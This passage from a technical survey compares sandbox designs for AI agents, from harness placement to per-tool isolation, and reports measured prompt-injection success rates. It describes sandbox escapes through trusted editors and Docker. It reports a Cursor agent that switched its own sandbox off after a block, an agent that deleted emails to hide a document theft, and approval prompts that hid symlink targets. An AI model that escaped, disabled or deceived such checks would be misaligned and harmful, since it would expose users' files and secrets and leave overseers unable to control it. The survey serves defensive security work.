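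The 100% blocking rate was also measured on commands that were already on the list, so it is not evidence that the list would stop an attacker who rewords a command. Rashidi's survey found that most published lists of this kind are vulnerable to rewording. Rollback has a more basic gap because it depends on an error message. If the developer's agent deletes the test that exposes the customer's bug, the command succeeds and the system keeps the change.

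Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but his timings don't support that number. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Most of the extra time was spent copying a 250-megabyte workspace. DeltaBox avoids this kind of full copy.

Neither system can undo a sent email. Dong and colleagues and Yan both acknowledge that rollback works only inside the sandbox, and that reversing a change to an outside database, for instance, takes a separate action. *Cordon* (2026) describes a later design that holds outside effects back until the agent's task is ready to commit, so an email reply would wait in a queue with the file changes that led to it. The system can then block a bad message before sending it, provided that its checks flag the message as bad.

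### What a strong engine leaves open

Even a fully patched Firecracker microVM would not stop the attack in the hostile bug report if the tokens for the developer's mailbox and drive were inside the microVM with the agent. The agent would use the tokens to fetch and send her documents, and Firecracker would correctly forward those requests as ordinary network traffic.

Poor settings can also weaken a sandbox that has a good isolation engine. If a developer shares her home folder with the microVM so that the agent can find her projects, the agent can also read any keys stored there. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers to combine gVisor with network controls and continuous monitoring.

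A test of the engine can't show which addresses the agent may contact, which tokens it holds or what its tools will accept. Even Daytona's container, the easiest of the five to attack from inside, would stop this theft if the developer cut off its network access. Without network access, the agent also couldn't read the customer's email.

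## What runs inside the sandbox and what stays outside

With any engine, the developer has to decide which parts of the agent share a sandbox with the commands the model writes. The harness matters most because it holds the conversation and the keys and controls which commands need approval.

### The harness and the shell in one sandbox

In the layout that Chase calls "agent in sandbox", the developer installs the whole agent in a container and sends it requests over the network. When she asks for the bug fix, the harness builds the prompt inside the container and sends it to the model provider. The container therefore needs a network route to the provider and an API key. The model returns a shell command, and the harness runs it in the same container.

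In the simplest set-up, the harness and the model's commands run under the same user account. If the attacker's email has led the model to write a hostile command, that command can read the model key and the whole conversation, including every email the agent has opened. It can also copy the agent's code and standing instructions, which would worry a company that sells the agent. It may also be able to edit the approval rules and the logs.

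Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, adds that no part of such an agent can have more rights than its shell. If the agent needs a tool that fetches web pages, the container has to allow web access, and then every script the model writes has it too.

The layout is still popular because the agent works as it would on the developer's laptop, with direct access to its files, and she can test it there first. But she has to rebuild the container image whenever she changes the agent, and the container has to be running before the agent can answer.

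### Moving the harness outside

OpenAI separates the "harness" from "compute". The harness runs the agent loop, handles approvals and keeps records, while compute is the sandbox where commands run.

Under this split, the harness runs on the developer's server and calls the model with a key that never leaves the server. When the model requests a shell command, the harness checks whether the command needs approval before sending it to the sandbox.

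| | Harness inside the sandbox | Harness outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Starts in the sandbox | Starts on the developer's server |
| Conversation state | In the sandbox, with the project files | On the server |
| Keys | Model key, and usually tool keys, in the sandbox | On the server, apart from any that commands need |
| Approvals | The harness decides, within reach of hostile code | The harness decides before the sandbox receives the command |
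| What a hostile command can reach | Everything above, the project files and all permitted addresses | Project files, attached storage, any keys left there and permitted addresses |

The split also changes how developers recover from crashes and attacks. OpenAI stores the harness's record of messages and approvals separately from snapshots of the sandbox's files, so the conversation survives if the sandbox crashes. After an attack, though, the developer has to clean up both the conversation and the files, because injected text stays in the conversation if she only discards the sandbox, and a hostile script may remain in the files if she starts a new conversation from an old snapshot.

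The main drawback of running the harness outside the sandbox is slower execution, according to Chase. Every command has to cross the network to the sandbox and back, and the delay adds up in a job with many small commands. But the developer pays for the sandbox only while it is running code, and one harness can use several sandboxes at once.

A hostile command can still influence the harness, because the command's output goes into the prompt and may contain further instructions. The harness's own rules can also be unsafe. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked agents that handle code submissions without a person checking each step. In the attack on Anthropic's agent, the harness approved a command that looked safe, then published its output by default. Together these steps leaked secrets,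 though either alone would have been harmless. Moving a harness with those two rules to another machine would not have prevented the leak.

### How Claude Cowork's loop left its virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has used both layouts. Anthropic first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Users chose a folder to share with the virtual machine, and their passwords and keys stayed in the host's keychain. Anthropic wanted this fixed boundary for users who can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

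The loop ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, and no outside program was authorized to let a command bypass the boundary. Claude Code, by contrast, has a privileged process outside its sandbox that determines whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

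Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, because the agent loop ran there. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which run on the user's own computer, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit, and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some had to connect to other programs on the host, such as a database, and could not have worked inside. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

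Anthropic says that moving the loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses available to code that the agent runs. This argument is reasonable for shell commands. But according to Anthropic's help page for administrators, the conversation, file reads and writes in connected folders, web fetches and local plugin MCP servers all run directly on the computer in this version. The application's permission system, not the virtual machine, controls these. A mistake in the file tool's path check could therefore expose the user's disk, whereas if the tool ran inside the virtual machine, the virtual machine would still limit which files it could reach. Anthropic gives no attack rates from before and after the move, so "minimal" is its judgement of the design.

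An outer process that can grant exceptions is also a risk. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (October 2026) reported an attack on the code editor Cursor by the firm Forever Security. A web page gave the agent a hidden command, the user approved it with one keypress, and Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw. Cowork's original design gave the agent no switch for turning the sandbox off.

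The virtual machine's limits have turned out to be weaker than Anthropic described. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports a July finding by the firm Accomplish AI that Cowork on a Mac had shared the computer's entire file system with the virtual machine, where only the machine's root account (its administrator) could see it. A flaw in the guest kernel gave the agent root access, which let it reach files all over the Mac. Anthropic had said that two of the virtual machine's six isolation mechanisms would survive an attacker with root access, but the limit on host files evidently wasn't one of them. The fault was in the file sharing, so the position of the loop doesn't explain it.

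On Windows, the firm Armadin found that a program already running on the host could make Cowork run commands as root in the virtual machine and lift the network limits on them. Anthropic doesn't count this as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). This is reasonable, since such an attacker could probably read the user's files anyway. But the finding shows that Cowork's limits depend on the security of the software outside the virtual machine that sets them.

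Cowork's agent loop and code execution now both run on Anthropic's servers by default. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates this change to July 2026 and says existing desktop users can still run Cowork locally.

### Tools that run beside the sandbox

Many products sandbox the shell but let other tools, such as Cowork's file tool, run outside the sandbox with all the user's rights. The Codex sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers. NVIDIA warns that hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events, and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox too.

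A file tool outside the sandbox depends on its own checks, which can fail in simple ways. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes one such fault, which the security firm Wiz found in six coding assistants and called GhostApproval. A malicious project could contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, with a harmless name and a target outside the project folder. When the assistant wrote to the link, it would change the target file.

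Approval prompts didn't reliably stop this, because several of them hid the real target. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude's settings, but the prompt showed the user only an edit to a project file. Windsurf, another assistant, wrote the change to disk before showing its "accept" and "reject" buttons. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the fault. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code follow a link to its target before asking for approval.

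Built-in browsers have caused similar trouble. Forever Security found that in Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's editor VS Code, one click on a page stored in a malicious project could expose the rest of the disk. Claude Desktop and VS Code limited such a page to its project folder, but the limit didn't apply to background scripts that the page started. Codex had no folder limit for these pages. A sandbox around the shell doesn't prevent this, because the browser reads the files itself.

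NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire code editor, along with every hook, MCP start-up script and tool call. This covers the gaps, but it is the agent-in-sandbox layout with even more inside. The developer's keys would be inside too, unless something outside the sandbox supplied them only when needed.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Some project settings can start programs, so just opening a project can be risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers sent Anthropic several reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer would download a project to review someone's changes, and its settings file would define a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's hook ran immediately.

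This attack happened before anyone had typed a prompt, so it didn't involve the model, and there was no injection to resist or tool call to check. A sandbox that covers only the agent's shell commands wouldn't have contained it either. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by not reading or running project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

That fix is clearly right, but it makes security depend heavily on the trust prompt. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the browser research for Forever Security, told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic and Microsoft nevertheless cited this prompt when they declined Forever's reports. Weizman has an interest in seeing his findings accepted, but his account of how people behave is plausible. A project can also remain dangerous after the user trusts it. Maher (2026),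 in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog, which found that MCP settings supplied by a trusted project could influence Codex before the user typed a first prompt.

### Seven escapes through trusted software

An agent can also create such settings itself while it works. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security firm Pillar, wrote in a column for SC Media that the firm presented seven case studies at the Black Hat conference in 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes all seven. In almost every case, the agent wrote or contacted something that the sandbox's rules permitted, and trusted software outside completed the escape, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself. Gemini CLI and Antigravity, which appear in the table, are Google's coding tools.

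| Product | What the agent could write or use | How the boundary failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The project's copy of the Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension ran it outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | The editor's Git extension acted on them | Fixed |
| Cursor | A file that defines hooks | Cursor ran the hook outside the sandbox | Fixed |
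| Antigravity | A file that defines editor tasks | The editor later ran the task by itself | Google rated it hard to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A connection to Docker, a background program with wide rights | Docker did things that the agent could not | Fixed |
| Codex | A Git command on the list of safe commands | The list covered the command's name but ignored its arguments | Fixed |
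| Antigravity | System features that the sandbox profile had not blocked | The agent could use them to run code outside the sandbox | Google rated it hard to exploit |

In the first four cases, the agent changes a file in the project folder, as it must be able to do, and a program with the user's full rights later treats that file as instructions. A microVM around the shell wouldn't prevent this if the editor still opened the same folder on the host. Moving the harness wouldn't prevent it either, because the editor reads the file. A remote sandbox with its own copy of the project should prevent it, but only until the developer copies the agent's work back to her machine and opens it.

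NVIDIA's rule against writing to configuration files would probably have stopped the cases with hooks and editor tasks. The Python interpreter and the oddly named Git folder are harder to stop, because a designer must know in advance that some program will run them. Cohen and colleagues object to lists of forbidden items for this reason and prefer to deny everything by default. They would also apply the agent's limits to any helper program that acts on its files.

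Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handover, so its emphasis is unsurprising. The flaws seem real, since the vendors fixed five of the seven and Google accepted the other two as valid. But the case studies give no success rates. An attacker would also need to hijack the agent first, and Google cited that difficulty when it gave its two cases a lower rating.

### Attacks on four open-source agents

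*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to comparing designs. The researchers attacked four personal assistants that can use a shell, send messages and install "skills", which are packages of third-party instructions and programs. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default. IronClaw runs individual tools in small sandboxes, but only when it calls them directly rather than through an MCP server. Nanobot has an optional sandbox, which the researchers switched on. NemoClaw puts a complete OpenClaw agent inside a container and filters its network traffic through a separate gateway.

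The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent. Some came from another person allowed to message the agent, and the rest came through a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every test, and a kernel monitor recorded what the agent actually did. The agents used Qwen3.5-122B, which readily followed the attackers' instructions.

An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in up to three trials. This rule favours the attacker, which is sensible when one success is enough to do harm. An attack that works 30% of the time would count as successful about 66% of the time. Failures are less informative because, by the Wilson formula, three in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 56%, although a fixed file limit would normally give the same result every time.

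The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each agent.

| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent runs tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Files and secrets that a sandbox should protect | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
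| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandboxes were effective at protecting what they were built to protect. All five attacks on protected files and secrets worked on OpenClaw, but only two of 15 worked on the other three agents combined. Both succeeded because of small mistakes, which let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and read the standing instructions that NemoClaw gives its model.

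NemoClaw's container protected the agent's program files and most secrets, but all five attacks between users or between skills succeeded because every user and every skill was inside the same container. Pirch and colleagues conclude that adopting only some security measures blocks only some of the attacks. On all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent message a stranger.

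These results depend on the model. When the researchers ran the same attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 succeeded, and all five attacks on protected files and secrets failed even though OpenClaw still had no sandbox. Some attacks failed because GPT-5.5 refused to carry them out, and the researchers didn't rework the attacks to get around these refusals. The runs with Qwen are better evidence about the sandboxes because Qwen carried out every attack when nothing blocked it.

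IronClaw keeps its main program outside the tool sandboxes, while NemoClaw puts the whole agent inside one. They also differ in features, program code and messaging service, and four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it can do less. The study is therefore not a controlled test of where the harness should go. Chase and OpenAI don't provide one either, since they argue from the design and report no attack rates.

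A controlled test would run the same agent with its harness inside the sandbox and then outside it, changing nothing else. The tester could replay the same hostile commands each time and record which of the model key, the conversation, the approval rules and the logs they reached. The tester would also need to open the project in an ordinary editor afterwards, or the test would miss the kind of escape that Pillar found.

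### Approvals and visibility

The position of the boundary also affects how well people can supervise an agent. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Users approved about 93% of the earlier prompts and may read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report a new approval rate. The drop in prompts also doesn't show whether the agent takes fewer harmful actions.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will keep working as commands become more complex and people run several agents at once. Claude Code can also hand approvals to a second model, which blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses around 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore presents this model as an extra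 safeguard inside a sandbox.

Stronger isolation can make it harder for a company's security staff to supervise an agent. Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack. When Cowork ran entirely in a local virtual machine, that software could detect only a single process, not what the agent did inside it. Anthropic let administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. When the loop runs on the host, the software should be able to detect Cowork's file edits there, but not the commands inside the virtual machine. When Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, the software can't monitor even the loop. According to Harmonic Security, companies on the Enterprise plan have been able to retrieve full transcripts of Cowork sessions since late August 2026, but Cowork is still missing from the ordinary audit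 log.

Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. In the study by Pirch and colleagues, attackers could get three of the four agents to tamper with their own log files. Even an intact log may not reveal a theft. Anthropic points out that if an injection makes the agent send out documents through a permitted tool, as in the hostile bug report, the log will show only a successful, authorised call.

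## A separate sandbox for each tool or app

In the developer's single sandbox, the hostile bug report could reach her documents because the model that read her mail also had access to her drive. A separate sandbox for each tool should prevent this, but whether it does depends on what is separated. Some designs separate only the tools' programs, while others also separate the model and the text it reads.

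### How one tool uses another's rights

In a shared environment, a hijacked agent has the combined rights of all its tools. Let R_mail, R_drive and R_shell stand for each tool's blast radius. One injected email can then give the attacker

R_mail ∪ R_drive ∪ R_shell.

If each tool has its own sandbox, an attacker who takes over the mail part gets

R_mail ∪ M,

where M is whatever the other parts will do in response to messages from the mail part. If the designer allows no messages, M is empty, but the agent can't attach a file to a reply. If the drive part answers every request, M includes all of R_drive and the separation has gained nothing.

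A malicious supplier can also exploit the combined rights by hiding instructions in a tool's description, because the harness puts every tool's description into the prompt. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a description that tells the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and pass it to a "diagnostic" tool. The poisoned tool doesn't need the right to read the file, because the agent can read it with a different tool.

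Tools can also interfere with each other without using any rights. Wu and colleagues built two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and had Quick Ride instruct the model to add $10 to every Metro Hail fare. With both apps in one prompt, the model did so. In another test, neither app was malicious, but a fiction-writing app instructed the model to be imaginative and a medical app instructed it to be factual. A user who reported fatigue and pain got a mixture of story and diagnosis. Separate processes would not have prevented either problem, because the apps affected each other through the model's prompt.

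Recent models still misuse the combined rights of their tools when an attacker tells them to. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran ten real MCP servers with 122 tools in one container, a set-up called GrantBox. They tested four models with 500 injection attacks in each of two modes, and the attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time on average. Against GPT-5, 90.2% succeeded when the model chose each tool as it went and 71.2% when it wrote a full plan first.

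GrantBox's container protected the machine underneath, but the servers still had rights over cloud systems, databases and personal data. The experiment included no defences and no version with the servers in separate sandboxes, so it doesn't show how much separation would help. Separation might not stop all of these attacks. Each was designed around at most two servers, and an attack that needs only one server's rights could still work if the injection arrived through that server.

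### One request through IsolateGPT

IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, separates the model as well as the tools. A central hub interacts with the user, and each app runs in a "spoke" with its own instance of a language model and its own memory. The hub and every spoke also have an operator, an ordinary program that passes messages according to fixed rules. It contains no language model, so it can't follow instructions injected into those messages.

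Suppose the developer asks IsolateGPT to answer a customer's email and attach the specification from her drive.

1. The hub's operator passes her request to the hub's planner, a language model that knows which apps she has. The planner picks the mail app as the main app and the drive as a helper.
2. The operator starts the mail spoke and, with her permission, sends it the request and any useful data from the hub's memory.
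3. The mail spoke's model makes its own plan. It has a general list of functions that the system supports, but it can't tell which apps she has installed. It finds that it needs a file from a drive.
4. With her consent, the mail spoke's operator asks the hub for that function. The hub returns the required formats for the request and the response, with a temporary identifier instead of the drive app's name.
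5. The mail spoke fills in the request. The hub compares it with its own plan, shows it to her, adds a warning if the request is unexpected, and forwards it if she agrees.
6. The drive spoke's operator checks the format and passes the request to the drive spoke's model, which fetches the file. The response goes back through the hub, again with her consent.
7. The mail spoke writes the reply and asks her before sending it.

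This one attachment could therefore produce five permission prompts. To reduce them, the user can grant most permissions once, for a session or permanently, but she can't permanently allow irreversible actions, such as sending an email or buying something. The operators discard badly formatted messages and can check dates, whole numbers and web addresses without her help. She has to check free text herself, because Wu and colleagues knew of no reliable way to detect malicious instructions automatically.

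The operating-system isolation is fairly light. Each spoke is a separate process with a system-call filter, limits on memory and processor time, and network access only to its own app's domain. All the spokes share the host's kernel. Wu and colleagues were mainly concerned with apps that influence each other through language.

### What the comparison with VanillaGPT measured

To test the design, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, which has the same features but no isolation, and ran both systems on GPT-4. They used the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, and added 544 designed to steal data from the system's memory. The first three rows of the table combine narrower categories from their results, weighted by the number of attacks.

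| Attacker's aim | Attacks | VanillaGPT: attack succeeded | IsolateGPT: permission request appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another app do harm | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the system's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All attacks | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The two percentage columns measure different things. VanillaGPT's 20.2% is the share of attacks that succeeded, while IsolateGPT's 7.6% is the share that reached the user for a decision. If users refused every request, no attacks would succeed. If they approved 93%, as Claude Code's users did with its prompts, about 7.1% of all attacks would succeed. That estimate may be too high, because all of IsolateGPT's requests in this test carried a warning, whereas most of the commands Claude Code's users approved were presumably harmless.

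Even 7.1% is well below 20.2%, so the design seems to stop some attacks before the user is involved. The test doesn't show why, because IsolateGPT also gives its models different prompts from VanillaGPT's, and GPT-4 may have ignored more of the injections for that reason. The model already ignored many attacks in VanillaGPT, where nearly 80% failed without any isolation. The rates for stealing from memory were low because many attacks asked for data under names that the memory didn't use.

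The perfect warning rate may not hold for requests like the developer's. In an InjecAgent test, the user's request needs one app and the injected text calls for another, so the app the attacker is trying to use is not in the hub's plan. The developer's request needs both the mailbox and the drive. If a hijacked mail spoke sent the drive a request for a confidential document, the hub's plan would already have the two apps working together, so the hub might not warn her.

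Wu and colleagues also tested real mail and drive apps with a hostile email. VanillaGPT sent out a sensitive document, then deleted the incoming and outgoing emails to hide the theft. IsolateGPT prevented the theft because the user refused permission. This shows that the user gets a chance to stop the attack, but the testers had decided in advance to refuse any request with a warning, so it doesn't show whether real users would refuse.

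Isolation did not reduce the quality of the work. IsolateGPT and VanillaGPT both completed every task that used one app or several independent apps, and both gave the right final answer on 95% of tasks where apps had to work together. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for 78 of the 103 queries (75.73%), but 42 of the 103 used no apps. Tasks where apps worked together, like the developer's request, took about 49 seconds on average with IsolateGPT, compared with 25 with VanillaGPT. The tests granted permissions automatically, so the times leave out any wait for a person to read a prompt. On a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

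Wu and colleagues aimed to stop attacks from spreading between apps, so attacks that stay within one app are outside the design's scope. A hostile email can still take over the mail spoke's model and misuse the mailbox, subject only to the consent rule for irreversible actions.

### Attacks on the hub

An attacker who can influence the hub doesn't need to break into another spoke. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated three such attacks on IsolateGPT, again with two ride-hailing apps.

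The attack on planning used the malicious app's description, which contained an instruction to leave out the competitor. The hub's planner reads every app's description to decide which apps to use. The user saw only one fare, with no sign that the planner had excluded the other app.

The other two attacks used an app's output. In one, the malicious app returned a message that all fare apps were compromised. IsolateGPT stopped before querying the honest app and reported only a technical problem to the user. In the other, the output contained instructions to report an inflated fare for the competitor, and IsolateGPT did so. This attack had the same effect as the $10 attack that Wu and colleagues had reported blocking, but it came through the app's output instead of its description.

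The planning attack violates Wu and colleagues' explicit assumption that someone reviews each app before it enters the store. That assumption is doubtful for MCP. Errico and colleagues point out that a supplier can list a server in the official MCP registry without any code review, by proving ownership of a code repository or web domain.

The output attacks are more damaging because they let one app affect another, which IsolateGPT was supposed to prevent. The two papers describe the hub differently. In Wu and colleagues' account, the hub's operator has no language model, and an empty spoke combines the apps' answers. In Li and colleagues' account, an execution manager with a language model reads each answer and chooses the next app. Either way, some model has to read both fares to compare them, and a malicious app can put instructions for that model in its answer. Li and colleagues tried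 the attacks on a single example request, so their results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work.

### Planning before reading

ACE, a system proposed by Li and colleagues, keeps app output away from the models that plan the work. It handles a request in three stages.

A language model first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. It has no list of the user's installed apps, so it invents the ones it needs, such as a document loader and an email sender. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.

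ACE then matches each invented app to a real one. It judges every pair separately, so one app's description can't get another app rejected. Before running anything, ACE checks where the plan would send information. Each kind of data has a security class, and data of class c₁ may go to a destination of class c₂ only if the rules permit that flow, written c₁ ⊑ c₂. A plan that loads bank details and sends them through an email app cleared only for personal data would fail this check.

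In the last stage, ACE runs each app in its own container, and an orchestrator passes data between them. An app's output goes to the next step as a number, a string or some other fixed type, and never enters the planning model's prompt, so any instructions in a string are treated as data.

None of the 1,054 InjecAgent attacks caused ACE to run an attacker's app. This mainly confirms that the code follows the design, in which an attacker's text can't add a step to an existing plan. ACE also stopped the three attacks on IsolateGPT.

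ACE completed 75.2% of the tasks with its best combination of models, but 47.2% when GPT-4o did both the planning and the matching. A task counted as complete if ACE chose the right app and the app ran without an error. Many failures came from the matching stage, where ACE had to find a real equivalent for each app the planner had invented without a list of the available apps.

The developer's bug report would be a hard case because she can't say in advance what needs fixing. That information is in the email. ACE could pass the email as a string to a code-fixing app, but if that app used its own language model, the model would read the attacker's text and could write bad code, although it couldn't call the mailbox or the drive. The information check also can't distinguish between files in the same security class. If her whole drive has one class, a rule that lets her email the specification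 also lets her email the contracts. ACE also relies on the user to label every source correctly, and its threat model excludes container escapes.

### Containers for MCP servers

MCP servers are the present-day equivalent of most of the apps in these experiments. A server on the user's computer usually runs as a separate process but has all of the user's file permissions. Errico and colleagues found that in 2025, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications ran these servers without a sandbox by default.

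Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in its own container or virtual machine. It should have a read-only file system apart from named folders, a list of permitted network addresses, and limits on memory, processor time and disk space. It should not inherit any passwords or settings from the host. These recommendations are sensible, but Errico and colleagues give no measurements of their effect, and all three work for companies that sell security or governance products.

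*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested file limits on real servers. For each tool, a language model drafted a list of the folders the tool should need, based on its description, its inputs and how the user starts it. The researchers' software then added the files the tool needs to run. Typically, a tool could change files in its working folder and read its own program files, but nothing else.

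Each candidate then had to pass three tests. Without the sandbox, a malicious input had to make the tool return a planted credential. Inside the sandbox, a harmless input had to work normally, and the malicious input had to fail. The researchers confirmed 150 vulnerable cases this way. They also reported other flaws to developers, which led to 13 security advisories. One of these flaws was in Anthropic's Git server, which could process a file from outside the user's project and reveal its contents.

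The 150 confirmed cases show that a narrow file limit can often stop a real attack without breaking the tool. Huang and colleagues counted a case only if the sandbox had contained it, so the cases don't show how often such limits fail. The tests also started from the malicious tool call, so they don't show how often an agent would make one. AgentBound, a related approach that Rashidi describes in his survey, derives each MCP server's permissions from its source code.

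Giving each server its own container doesn't stop one server's response from influencing calls to another, because in an ordinary MCP application one model reads every server's responses and can call every server. Moving GrantBox's ten servers into ten containers would probably stop few of its attacks, because each server would still receive a valid call from the agent and carry it out. The containers would help if one server's program were malicious, since it could no longer read the others' files and keys.

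A single server can also grant too many rights. According to Errico and colleagues, GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, including ones for reading proposed code changes and ones for deleting files. A sandbox around the whole server would keep all of those rights together, so limiting a task to the reading tools requires a separate permission for each tool.

### Separate agents and browser requests

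A designer can also separate an agent's work by task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, in which a permanent agent keeps the user's personal data and never contacts outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the data the task needs. A firewall checks what the temporary agent sends and receives, and another filter checks its answer before it reaches the permanent agent. The system then discards the temporary agent, so a prompt injection should not carry over to the next task.

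AgentSandbox was tested on AgentDojo in May 2025, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table compares attack success rates for AgentSandbox and a tool filter like the one Debenedetti and colleagues had tested.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Tool filter | AgentSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 49.31% | 15.28% | 5.56% |
| Slack | 74.29% | 6.67% | 3.81% |
| Travel | 27.14% | 10.71% | 7.14% |
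| Workspace | 26.67% | 2.92% | 0.83% |
| Average | 44.35% | 8.90% | 4.34% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 58.84% without a defence, but in their results that figure is the share of tasks the agent completed under attack. The correct average is 44.35%, so the improvement is smaller than their text claims, though still large. With AgentSandbox, the agent completed 82.00% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.81% without a defence and 71.24% with the tool filter.

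It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from separation, because the comparison tests AgentSandbox's temporary agents together with its data limits, firewall, output filter and automatically adjusted policies. The tool filter came fairly close on attack success without using separate agents. The attack inserted an "important message" into a tool's output, and nobody adapted it to AgentSandbox. The figures are therefore good evidence for the combination, but only against that attack on a 2024 model.

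Agents that operate a web browser need a different boundary, because the same click can open a document on one page and delete it on another. ceLLMate, another system in Rashidi's survey, restricts HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website. Any lasting change to an account has to reach the website in such a request, whatever the agent clicked. For the developer's drive, a rule at this level could allow requests that download a file and block those that share one. Whoever writes the rule would need to know which requests download files and which share them, and the website can change those requests.

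### Harmful text in a permitted message

Every useful design needs some messages between sandboxes, and an attacker can exploit them. Suppose an attacker has used the hostile bug report to take control of the mail spoke's model. The spoke, which is allowed to request documents from the drive by name, requests the current specification "and the supplier contracts it refers to". The request has the correct format, comes from the expected app and resembles what the developer wanted. If she approves it, the drive spoke will fetch the contracts without any component breaking its rules.

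An attacker can also use the text to attack the model that receives it. An operator can check that a field contains a string, but not whether the string will change the behaviour of the model that reads it. Messages travel in both directions, so a poisoned document on the drive can affect the mail spoke in the same way.

A narrower format limits what an attacker can send through it. If the mail spoke can only choose one of eight documents that the developer has approved for customers, its message carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The attacker can still make it choose the wrong document, but can't fit an instruction or a request for the contracts into three bits. The drawback is that the agent can't respond to a customer who needs a document outside those eight.

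Even a narrow format can carry a false value. For example, an app could return a fare that is $10 too high, and neither ACE's data types nor IsolateGPT's formats can verify that the fare is correct.

Permissions that last too long make the problem worse. If the developer lets the mailbox and the drive exchange data for a whole session, a hostile email she opens an hour later can exploit the permission she gave for an earlier task. Rashidi describes a design called PORTICO that withdraws each permission as soon as its subtask ends. This gives an attacker less time, but an attack can still succeed if the hostile email arrives during the task that needs the permission.

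Some attacks don't require messages between sandboxes. Errico and colleagues recount that in September 2025, an update to an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark made it blind-copy the attacker on every email. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week. A separate sandbox would have kept the server away from the user's drive and shell, but the server would still have sent the copies, because its purpose was to send email. To stop them, something outside the server would have had to check the recipients.

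## Control of network traffic and credentials

A mail server can't work without external network access, but its operator can limit where it connects and what it sends. An egress proxy enforces similar limits on an agent's outgoing requests, and a credential broker adds keys to approved requests so that the agent never holds them.

### One request through an egress proxy

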